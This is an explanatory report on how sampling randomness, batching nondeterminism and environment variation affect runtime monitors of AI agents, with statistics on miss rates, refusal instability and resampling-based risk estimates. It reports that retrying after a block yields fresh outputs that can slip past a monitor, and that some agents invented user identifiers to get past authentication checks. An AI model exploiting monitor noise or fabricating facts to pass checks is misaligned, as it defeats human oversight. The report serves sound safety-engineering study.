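# How output randomness changes runtime monitoring of AI agents

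## What does a runtime monitor do, and where does randomness enter?

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system as it runs and decides whether to allow, flag or interrupt that system's actions. It is used in addition to testing before release. The formal branch of runtime monitoring is called runtime verification. Methods that prove a system correct ahead of time usually need a complete and accurate model of it (Ferrando, 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*). A monitor instead checks the actual run against a precise statement of what must not happen.

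An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a database query, a tool carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. The model's inner workings are too opaque for proofs about how it will behave, so a monitor has to check its visible behaviour. But agents are also stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs, each with some probability. One safe run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. How weak depends on where the variation comes from, because engineers can switch some of it off but can only measure the rest. Some of the variation only looks random because the monitor lacks the information that would explain it.

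### The monitoring loop

Suppose a user asks a software agent to clear out old build files, and the agent proposes a command that deletes two folders, "build" and "output". The agent can regenerate "build" in a minute, but "output" may hold the only copy of a week's results.

A monitor handles the proposed command in four steps. First it collects the command, the user's request and any other information its designers have made available. It then uses this information to give the command a numerical score for how dangerous it is, and compares the score with a threshold. Finally, it lets the command run if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise it blocks the command, raises an alarm or hands control to a fallback. A fallback is a safer behaviour that takes over, which may be a halt, a restricted mode, a simple controller or a human. The loop then starts again with the next command.

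A run's trajectory is its full sequence of states, actions and observations. In the example, this includes the user's request, every command, every tool reply and the condition of the disk between steps. The risk is the probability that the run will violate the safety requirement if it continues from its current state. The requirement here might be that no file is permanently lost without the user's agreement. A monitor has no access to the risk itself, only to a risk estimate, which is a calculated value with some error.

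A monitor can err by raising an alarm on a safe run (a false alarm) or by raising none on an unsafe run (a miss). The false alarm rate is the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe runs that do not.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor of this type for the company's coding agent. Its final layer is a language-model classifier that checks shell commands and other risky actions before they run. A fast first pass, instructed to err towards blocking, answers only yes or no. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second pass reasons about the actions the first one flagged. Together, the two passes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from real use and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the second pass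 greatly reduced false alarms but increased misses, which is also the effect of raising the threshold for blocking an action.

These figures are per action, and the chance of an error somewhere in a run is much higher. If errors were independent, a run with 200 checked actions and a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would have a 55% chance of at least one needless block. Anthropic's design allows for this by telling a blocked agent the reason, so that it may try another approach. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

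The 17% miss rate is an estimate from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses, so it needs a confidence bound. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on the true value, calculated by a method that would be correct in a chosen share of repeated samples, often 95%. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, puts the true miss rate between 9% and 30%, assuming that the 52 cases are independent and typical of future cases. A developer who plans around 17% could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

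Human review is not an error-free standard for judging such a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that the company ran before making the feature the default on several plans. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

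### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top-scoring token to the others. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

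*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service agent can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. These options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent looks up the order 86.9% of the time and denies the request 0.1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, with the same scores, those shares are 45.3% and 7.9%. If the lowest-scoring option were deleting a folder, this change in temperature would raise the frequency of deletion from about one run in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

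In an agent, a small difference of this kind can grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next and so changes the later probabilities. Once the text contains a different command, the tool returns a different result, and the two runs continue from different situations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect in 60,000 trajectories of coding agents, using three models and two sets of surrounding software on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two runs of the same task came at the fifth token. When run with the surrounding software its developers had used to train it, that model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times, so on about 37% of tasks the five attempts included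 both a success and a failure. These were failures to fix a bug, not safety violations, but the mechanism is not specific to bugs.

### What remains at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token. This should make the output fixed, but in practice it still varies because of the arithmetic used to compute the scores.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and may add up the results in whatever order they finish. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is not the main reason a language model's outputs vary, although it had been a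 common explanation. The routines that language models use to generate text almost never depend on finishing order, and repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same answer each time.

A server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. Its routines split their sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size changes with how busy the server is. The system is deterministic from the operator's point of view, since identical traffic would produce identical results, but it seems random to a single user, who can't see the other traffic.

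To measure the effect, the lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with versions whose result does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with them, or 42 after some optimisation.

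LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon brought this approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead generate tokens by the fast, variable method, then verify them and roll back where the check fails. This slows only the requests that need determinism. Server operators can therefore make output repeatable with some loss of speed, but developers who use a model through a commercial interface generally cannot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's interface for which the answers still diverged, though at only a few token positions.

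*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured numerical noise on several processors and models, and found that the variation is negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, where the model strongly favours one option, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore matters most when deleting the folder and asking first are almost equally likely.

For whole agents, temperature zero delays divergence between runs but doesn't prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it moved the median first difference for DeepSWE-preview from token 5 to token 56, but did not shrink the spread of scores between repeated evaluations. Two runs at temperature zero had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. In one, the agent then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code,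 searched the whole directory, and fixed the bug. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate with the simpler of the two sets of software also fell at temperature zero, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Tools, hidden state and the monitor itself

Even a perfectly repeatable model would not make an agent repeatable, because the agent's environment changes. Files and web pages change, databases time out, and a colleague may save new results into the "output" folder between the monitor's check and the deletion. Hydari and Iqbal add that the model's input can vary even when the user types the same words, because a memory store or search tool may return something different. Developers can freeze these inputs in a test by recording and replaying them, but they mostly cannot do so in live use.

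Variation also comes from how the monitor describes the situation, because whatever the description leaves out looks like chance. The prototype in *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) sorts an agent's raw activity into a few states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", counts how often each state leads to each other one, and uses those counts to calculate the probability of eventual success or failure. Developers define the states by hand, which Koohestani names as a limitation.

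Suppose an agent is in a state called "about to delete a folder". In nine cases out of ten, a backup exists and the risk is 1%. In the tenth, there is no backup and the risk is 60%. A monitor that does not record backups will learn a risk of 6.9% and apply it to every deletion. That is the correct average, but it is too high when a backup exists and too low when none does. More runs will only make the 6.9% estimate more precise. The monitor could separate the two cases if it also recorded whether a backup exists.

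Anthropic made a correction of this kind to its monitor. The command "git reset --hard" is harmless in a project with no unsaved changes but destroys work in one that has them. Anthropic reports that the classifier now receives the project's current status before such a command runs. This change was part of a wider round of hardening that mostly gave the classifier more context about the environment. The miss rate on a set of artificial attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic deliberately withholds other information, such as the results that tools return, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. It accepts that the classifier therefore cannot distinguish whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

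Finally, the monitor may itself be a language model, in which case sampling and batching affect its score in the ways described above. The same command with the same history can score below the threshold on one call and above it on the next, especially when the score is close to the threshold. Combining several calls can reduce this noise, within limits. A study of refusals gives a rough idea of how large the noise is.

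### Larsen's refusal study

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied how often a model's decision to refuse a harmful request depends on chance. In the October 2026 version, four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts from two public collections. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for 70,080 replies in all. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its replies did not all get the same label.

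| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 (5 replies) | Flipped at temperature 1 (5 replies) | Flipped across all 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. One deviating reply in twenty is enough for a prompt to count as flipped, so the flip rate rises with the number of replies, and the last column is not comparable with the other two. The rate also depends on the labels. Averaged over the models, it was 24.9% with three labels, 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and 17.8% when it counted as compliance. The two lower figures apply to a monitor with a yes-or-no verdict.

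Some of the flips came from the judge, not the model. Larsen isolated these by looking at prompts for which all five replies at temperature zero were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. The true number could be much higher, because if the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them even if the replies never varied. The flip rates at temperature zero are thus poor evidence about the models, at least for Qwen 2.5. The rise in flips from temperature 0 to temperature 1 is harder to attribute to the judge, because its settings stayed the same.

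Borderline prompts varied most. In all four models, the more often a prompt obtained compliance, the less stable its labels were (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70). Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable group, with 89% of them below Larsen's cut-off for stability, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm fell below it. Probability alone predicts part of this pattern, since labels can vary most when a model refuses half the time and very little when it refuses 99% of the time. The pattern is still a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because a single observation is least informative for the cases nearest the threshold.

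Repetition also helps anyone trying to get a harmful answer. Among the 454 prompt-model combinations that produced any compliant replies, the median expected number of attempts before the first one was two. Similarly, an agent that retries after being blocked gets a new random output each time.

The study tested small models giving single replies, without tools, files or a second step. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave similarly, and the study cannot show how flips accumulate over an agent's trajectory. It shows that a safety decision can change when the same request is repeated, and that part of the measured change may come from the instrument used to measure it.

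### What a fixed seed fixes

Sampling takes its random draws from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that produces a fixed list of numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the seed, input, model and arithmetic are the same, the first draw uses the same probabilities and selects the same token. Each later draw then starts from the same text and probabilities, so the whole reply is the same. If the tools also return the same results, the entire run repeats.

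A fixed seed guarantees the same output only while the input stays the same. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.64 to asking the user first and 0.36 to deleting the folder, and the software chooses to ask whenever the random draw is below the probability of asking. The seed produces a draw of 0.63, so the agent asks on every replay. If the user then writes "remove" instead of "clear out" and the probability of asking falls to 0.62, the same draw makes the agent delete the folder. Fixing the seed selected one outcome for the first wording but didn't change the 36% probability of deletion, which a test that replays that wording a thousand times with the same seed will never reveal.

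Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two properties for this reason. They measure consistency by comparing repeated runs under identical conditions, and robustness by comparing performance before and after a change such as a paraphrased instruction or a renamed field. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder every time would be perfectly consistent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions but brittle when users rephrase their requests.

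Seeds remain useful for diagnosis. A developer who has a log of the context, tool results and settings can replay an incident and change one element at a time to find which one led to the deletion. Estimating how often the agent would delete the folder in live use requires new random samples and varied requests.

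## What can a monitor conclude from a single run?

Suppose the agent from the previous section clears out the old build files, and the user checks the disk and finds nothing missing. The user knows that this run obeyed the rule against permanently losing files without permission, but not how often the agent would break the rule if it repeated the task. A run-level claim concerns one trajectory, while a system-level claim concerns the probability of a violation across all the runs the system could produce.

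Classical runtime verification checks claims about a single run. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts it with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system. Checking one execution takes far less computation. The system's randomness does not affect this check, because the steps being checked have already happened, but it does matter when someone uses the result to draw conclusions about the system.

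### Satisfied, violated or inconclusive

A monitor usually has to judge a run before the run ends. Bauer and colleagues therefore define three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

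If an agent breaks the rule "never delete a folder that has no backup" even once, the verdict is "violated", whatever it does afterwards. But even after 10,000 harmless commands, the verdict is inconclusive while the run continues, because the next command might be the deletion. The rule "eventually report back to the user" is satisfied as soon as the agent reports, but a monitor can't conclude that it has been violated, however long the agent goes without reporting, because the agent could still do so. The rule "delete nothing until the user has confirmed" is violated if a deletion comes first and satisfied if the confirmation does.

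Some rules never get a definite verdict. For example, a monitor can never confirm or reject "Every request eventually gets an answer", because a late answer may still arrive and a new request may still go unanswered. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a count of 43 such rules among 97 taken from a collection of common software requirements.

These definitions assume a run that never ends, which suits a server better than an agent with a task to finish. Once the task is over, the run can't continue, so a monitor can determine whether it contains a forbidden deletion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses a finite-run version of the logic for this reason. A monitor can therefore confirm "never unsafe" for a finished run, but not for a run in progress or for the agent in general.

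### What a record of clean runs establishes

Let p be the probability that a run violates the rule. If runs are independent and p stays the same, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. At 95% confidence, the convention is to rule out every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

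p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, one clean run only rules out failure probabilities above 95%. An agent that deletes the wrong folder nine times out of ten would still pass a single test one time in ten. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is close to 3/n for large n, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

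The 95% describes how often the method would be right over many uses, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely it seemed, before the test, that the agent was dangerous.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to safety benchmarks. One public benchmark, AdvBench, has 520 harmful prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would produce no failures on 520 independent prompts only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a clean result barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it would occur 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders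 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### What counts as an independent run

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the conditions in which the agent will work. Replaying one input 299 times with a fixed seed and recorded tool results therefore counts as only one run. Less obvious forms of dependence have the same effect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one hidden variable determines the outcome of every attempt in a series. If the file-clearing agent's failures depend entirely on how a project arranges its folders, any number of clean runs on one project counts as a single observation about projects.

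The choice of unit can change the bound considerably. For a test of an evaluation procedure, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its formal safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive only. This is the cautious choice, since repeated tests of one component may all reflect that component's peculiarities.

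Published figures from AI companies often lack a usable n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several reports with zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even weaker evidence, because it may be rounded.

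It also matters whether an agent can keep its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. The evaluator starts the agent separately at each step and records whether it succeeds. Suppose the task has k steps, each with a small success probability p, and the agent makes B attempts at individual steps. Its chance of completing the task is about B·p^k if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about (Bp)^k / k! if it keeps its progress.

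In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each step of a four-step task. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than from the evaluator's prepared starting points. The test does not check this assumption.

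### When one run contains many trials

A single run of a stochastic system can certify something about it if the run is long enough to contain many trials. For example, a delivery robot might return to its dock after every trip. If its behaviour on each trip depends only on having started from the dock, the trips are independent. One run with 299 clean trips then shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability per trip is below 1%.

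Fischer's monitor uses repetition to reach verdicts on rules that older monitors leave inconclusive. It treats the system as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a backup server cycles through "idle", "copying" and "done", and the rule is that backups must keep succeeding forever. The monitor works as follows:

1. It records every state and transition in the run so far.
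2. It builds the Markov chain most likely to have produced that run. This chain contains only transitions that have occurred, because giving any probability to others would make the observed run less likely.
3. It finds the set of states in which the run is now circulating. In the reconstructed chain this set has no exit, so the run will visit each of its states again and again. The probability that the run satisfies the rule is therefore either 0 or 1. Here the set includes "done", so the verdict is "satisfied".
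4. It calculates how much confidence the verdict deserves.

The verdict can be wrong only if the set has an exit that the run has not yet taken, such as a full disk from which the server never recovers. Suppose every transition that can happen has a probability of at least p_min. If there were an exit from "copying", the server would have had at least that chance of taking it each time it left the state. The chance of missing the exit m times in a row is at most (1 − p_min)^m. The monitor therefore reports the confidence score

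(1 / (1 − p_min))^m

where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the set. The score is a likelihood ratio. A score of 20 means that the observed run is at least 20 times more likely under the reconstructed chain than under any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. With a p_min of 5%, 59 departures from each state give a score of about 21. This is the same arithmetic as the bound from 59 clean runs, with departures in place of runs. Fischer proves that the score grows without limit as the run continues, with probability 1.

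High confidence about one run does not justify high confidence about the system. Fischer tested the method on artificial chains in which about 58% of runs end in a loop that satisfies the rule and the rest end in failure. A run that settles in the good loop soon reaches a high score, even though about 42% of new runs would fail. Fischer needed many runs to estimate the 58%. When the loop was small, stopping each run once its score reached 100 gave accurate estimates sooner than using fixed-length runs. It was less efficient when the loop was large, because the run had to revisit every state in the loop many times.

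The method requires a finite number of states, full knowledge of the current state and a known minimum probability, p_min. Without this minimum, an exit could be so unlikely that not seeing it in the run would be no evidence that it doesn't exist, and Fischer shows that the score would then never rise above 1.

One-off agent tasks rarely meet these requirements. A language model's next action depends on the text so far, which grows at every step, so the agent's full state never repeats. When the current state is new, Fischer's monitor gives no verdict unless the rule is already settled. Broader states, such as the hand-defined ones in Koohestani's prototype, do repeat. But two visits to a broad state may not be true repeats, because they can carry very different risks. For example, one visit may involve a folder that has a backup and the other a folder that doesn't.

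The minimum probability is also a problem, because softmax gives every token some probability, however small. If p_min were one in a million, reaching a score of 20 would take about three million departures from every state in the loop. For most agents, the practical way to get repeated trials is to sample many separate runs, as statistical model checking does.

### Rules that do not depend on the agent's probabilities

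Some system-level claims can be justified by the system's design, without test runs of the agent. Suppose a program sits between the agent and the disk and rejects every operation that would delete the "output" folder. If all operations pass through this program and it works correctly, the agent can't delete the folder. This holds however often the agent tries, and whatever the temperature, prompt or model.

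*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response. For example, a money transfer can trigger a check on whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent must ask the user to approve it. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask a language model to reconsider. The software evaluates the rules before the action takes effect. This took about one to three milliseconds in tests where an agent's whole run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

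Wang and colleagues tested rules they wrote by hand and rules that o1, an OpenAI model, wrote from descriptions and examples.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | Intercepted over 90% of risky cases | Caught 87% of risky code |
| Household robot | Prevented all hazardous tasks in ten categories | 96% precision, 71% recall |
| Self-driving car | Complied with the law in all eight scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight scenarios |

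Precision is the share of flagged cases that were risky, and recall is the share of risky cases that the rules flagged. The hand-written rules had an advantage because the team based them on the risk descriptions in the benchmarks. The results therefore show that the language can express known hazards, but they don't show that rules written in it will catch hazards nobody listed.

The rules for the code-writing agent also made errors in both directions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, about one in six. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs that leak information through side effects such as timing. Enforcing safety rules on the household robot slightly reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

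### What rules leave out

A rule can only use conditions that a program can evaluate. "Do not pour liquid onto anything outside this list" is easy to check, and one rule of this kind prevented 96 of the robot's 250 risky scenarios. A program can't directly check "Do not damage anything the owner values", so someone must translate it into specific objects and actions. Rules written by o1 contained errors of this kind. Some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, one banned all pouring, even for watering plants, and another failed to classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that its own executable rules are not proof of a complete policy, and that a missing exception can still produce a wrong decision.

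The facts a rule checks must also be reliable. A rule that requires a customer number before a refund is useless if the agent can make one up. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. It also accepts each confirmation only once, so an agent that retries a failed change must ask again.

Many harms depend on a sequence of actions that are each acceptable alone. Dantas and colleagues judge that current runtime monitors, including AgentSpec, can give guarantees only about single steps or short sequences. They describe Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about order, such as authentication before data access, while the model is generating its action. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed.

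Blocking a bad action does not make the agent finish the task properly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on airline and retail customer service with a verifier that could reject their actions. The verifier intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Many agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication.

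However, this result is weak evidence about deterministic rules, because the verifier was the same small open language model that ran the agent, and the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small deterministic checks could increase task success by blocking database changes that would have made the task impossible.

### Where randomness matters

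A deterministic rule can specify what an agent is allowed to do, even when the agent runs on a stochastic language model. If the agent proposes deleting "output", a program can compare the command with a list of protected folders and get the same answer every time. It can check a finished log in the same way. Dantas and colleagues call deterministic safety specifications a mismatch for stochastic language models, but that is right only for rules about what the agent will probably do.

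Ferrando distinguishes checking an observed run from predicting a future violation, and prediction does depend on the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent instead proposes renaming "output" to "build". Nothing is lost yet, but a later clean-up step may delete the renamed folder. To estimate that risk, a monitor needs to know how the agent tends to continue from this point, and a single run shows only one possible continuation. The same limit applies to inferences about the agent itself, such as whether a new version deletes the wrong folder less often than the old one.

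Randomness also matters when the monitor is a language model, since its verdict on the same command can vary from call to call. AgentSpec's rules fire predictably, but when it responds to a violation by prompting a language model to reconsider, the model's decision may also vary.

Even when a rule's guarantee holds for any agent, how much it interferes with tasks depends on the agent. A ban on deleting "output" rarely interrupts an agent that rarely tries to, but it may stop another agent on every task. The robot's 4-point loss on safe tasks was measured with one agent under one set of rules, so a developer who changes the model would have to measure it again.

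## Can resampling an agent measure its risk?

Resampling runs the same agent many times from its current state to show how it tends to continue. The share of runs that end in a violation estimates the risk. The sampling error of this estimate is easy to calculate, but errors from whoever judges the runs and from any simulated environment are harder to measure.

### The procedure

In the earlier example, the file-clearing agent proposes renaming "output" to "build", and a later clean-up step may delete the renamed folder. A developer can estimate the risk of allowing the rename in four steps:

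1. Freeze the state just after the rename. This means saving everything that affects what happens next, including the text in the model's context, the files on disk and settings such as the temperature.
2. Draw N continuations from the saved state, each with a fresh random seed.
3. Judge each continuation as safe or unsafe. A fixed rule can do this if the requirement is simple ("did any file without a backup disappear?"). Otherwise a human or a language model has to.
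4. Report the unsafe share.

Let S be the frozen state and R a continuation, and let J(R) be 1 if the continuation is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The risk and its estimate are

r = P(J(R) = 1 | S)

r̂ = (1/N) Σ J(R_n)

Resampling gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the agent's risk, which averages over random continuations instead of calculating over every possible one. The estimate is correct on average if the continuations are independent, the judge makes no mistakes, and the agent runs under the same conditions as in live use. Sampling at a different temperature, for example, would measure the risk of a different system.

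### The next action or the whole run

Resampling takes the least compute when it draws only the agent's next action. This estimates how often the agent would immediately propose something forbidden, without running any tools. But it misses harm that takes several steps. For example, a hundred sampled next actions might all be harmless directory listings, even if half of the full runs go on to delete a folder.

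Sampling whole continuations captures this but takes much more computation. A monitor that drew 16 full continuations before every step of a 50-step task would generate about 20,400 steps to supervise 50.

Whole continuations also have side effects. If the agent ran 16 times on the real disk, the first run could delete the folder and leave nothing to test in the other 15. Each continuation therefore needs its own copy of the environment in a sandbox, a space where actions can't affect anything outside it. A disk snapshot is enough for files, and a test copy may be enough for a database, but emails, payments and other people's websites can't be restored from a snapshot.

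Developers can resample an agent without its real tools by having a language model write plausible tool replies. In September 2026, Anthropic used this method to study incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It resampled single actions and longer continuations, with a Claude model imitating the tools. Anthropic warns that simulated replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the agent may behave differently. The resulting risk estimate may therefore not match the risk in the real environment.

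### What 16 samples can show

The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true risk, is

√(r(1 − r)/N)

With 16 sampled continuations and a true risk of 50%, the standard error of the estimated risk is 12.5 percentage points. Any estimate from 25% to 75% is therefore within two standard errors of the true risk and would not be surprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

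If none of the 16 continuations is unsafe, r̂ is zero and the standard error formula also gives zero, so it can't be used to measure the uncertainty. The zero-failure bound from the previous section puts the risk below 17% with 95% confidence, which is weak assurance for an action that could destroy a week's work. A state with a 5% risk produces 16 clean continuations 44% of the time, and a state with a 1% risk does so 85% of the time. Sixteen samples can distinguish a very dangerous state from a fairly safe one, but they can't show that a state is safe enough for an irreversible action. Statistical model checking addresses how many samples a given claim needs.

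### Huang et al.'s guardrail

Drawing 16 continuations before every decision is too slow for most live use. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) do the sampling in advance and train a second model to predict its result. Another monitor is also called ProbGuard, so this report uses "Huang et al.'s guardrail" for this one.

The guardrail monitors a chatbot's reply as it is being written. To make training data, the team gave harmful prompts to open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and stopped each reply after 5 to 15 tokens. The team then sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens from each partial reply, and a judge model labelled them. The guardrail was trained to predict the share labelled unsafe.

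The guardrail receives the prompt and, for each token so far, the 50 most likely candidates with their probabilities. It turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages these lists, weighted by probability. If a reply begins with "Sorry" but was almost as likely to begin with "Sure", the average reflects both options.

Training minimises the loss

−[C log Ĉ + (1 − C) log(1 − Ĉ)]

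where C is the sampled share and Ĉ is the prediction. Each target is noisy because it comes from only 16 samples. But the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the noise largely cancels out over many similar examples.

Huang and colleagues evaluate the predictions with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the sampled share. On one set of 1,000 prompts, with the model Qwen3-8B and ten tokens of each reply, the guardrail scored 0.014 and the best of 13 existing methods scored 0.115. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 12 and 34 percentage points. Over all nine combinations of model and prompt set, the guardrail's score ranged from 0.004 to 0.069, so its typical error was 26 points at worst.

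Most of the improvement seems to come from training on sampled shares rather than from the token probabilities. A version that received only the chosen tokens scored 0.016 on the same Qwen3-8B test, almost as good as the full guardrail. The probabilities helped more with Llama 3, where they reduced the score from 0.029 to 0.023.

The team also checked whether 16 continuations were enough, using 128 as the reference.

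| Continuations | Typical error against 128 | Safe/unsafe decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

The average error at 16 resamples is well below the worst case of 0.125, which suggests that most of these states had a risk near 0 or 1. The error is larger than this average for states near the threshold.

Sampling more continuations would not correct the judge's mistakes. On a labelled test set, the team's judge caught 94.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates hold for the continuations, a state with no risk would get an average estimate of 5.8%, and extra samples would only bring the estimate closer to that wrong value. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. For example, an observed unsafe share of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.058)/(0.944 − 0.058), or 16%.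 The choice of judge matters a lot, since GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41% of the safe replies in the same test.

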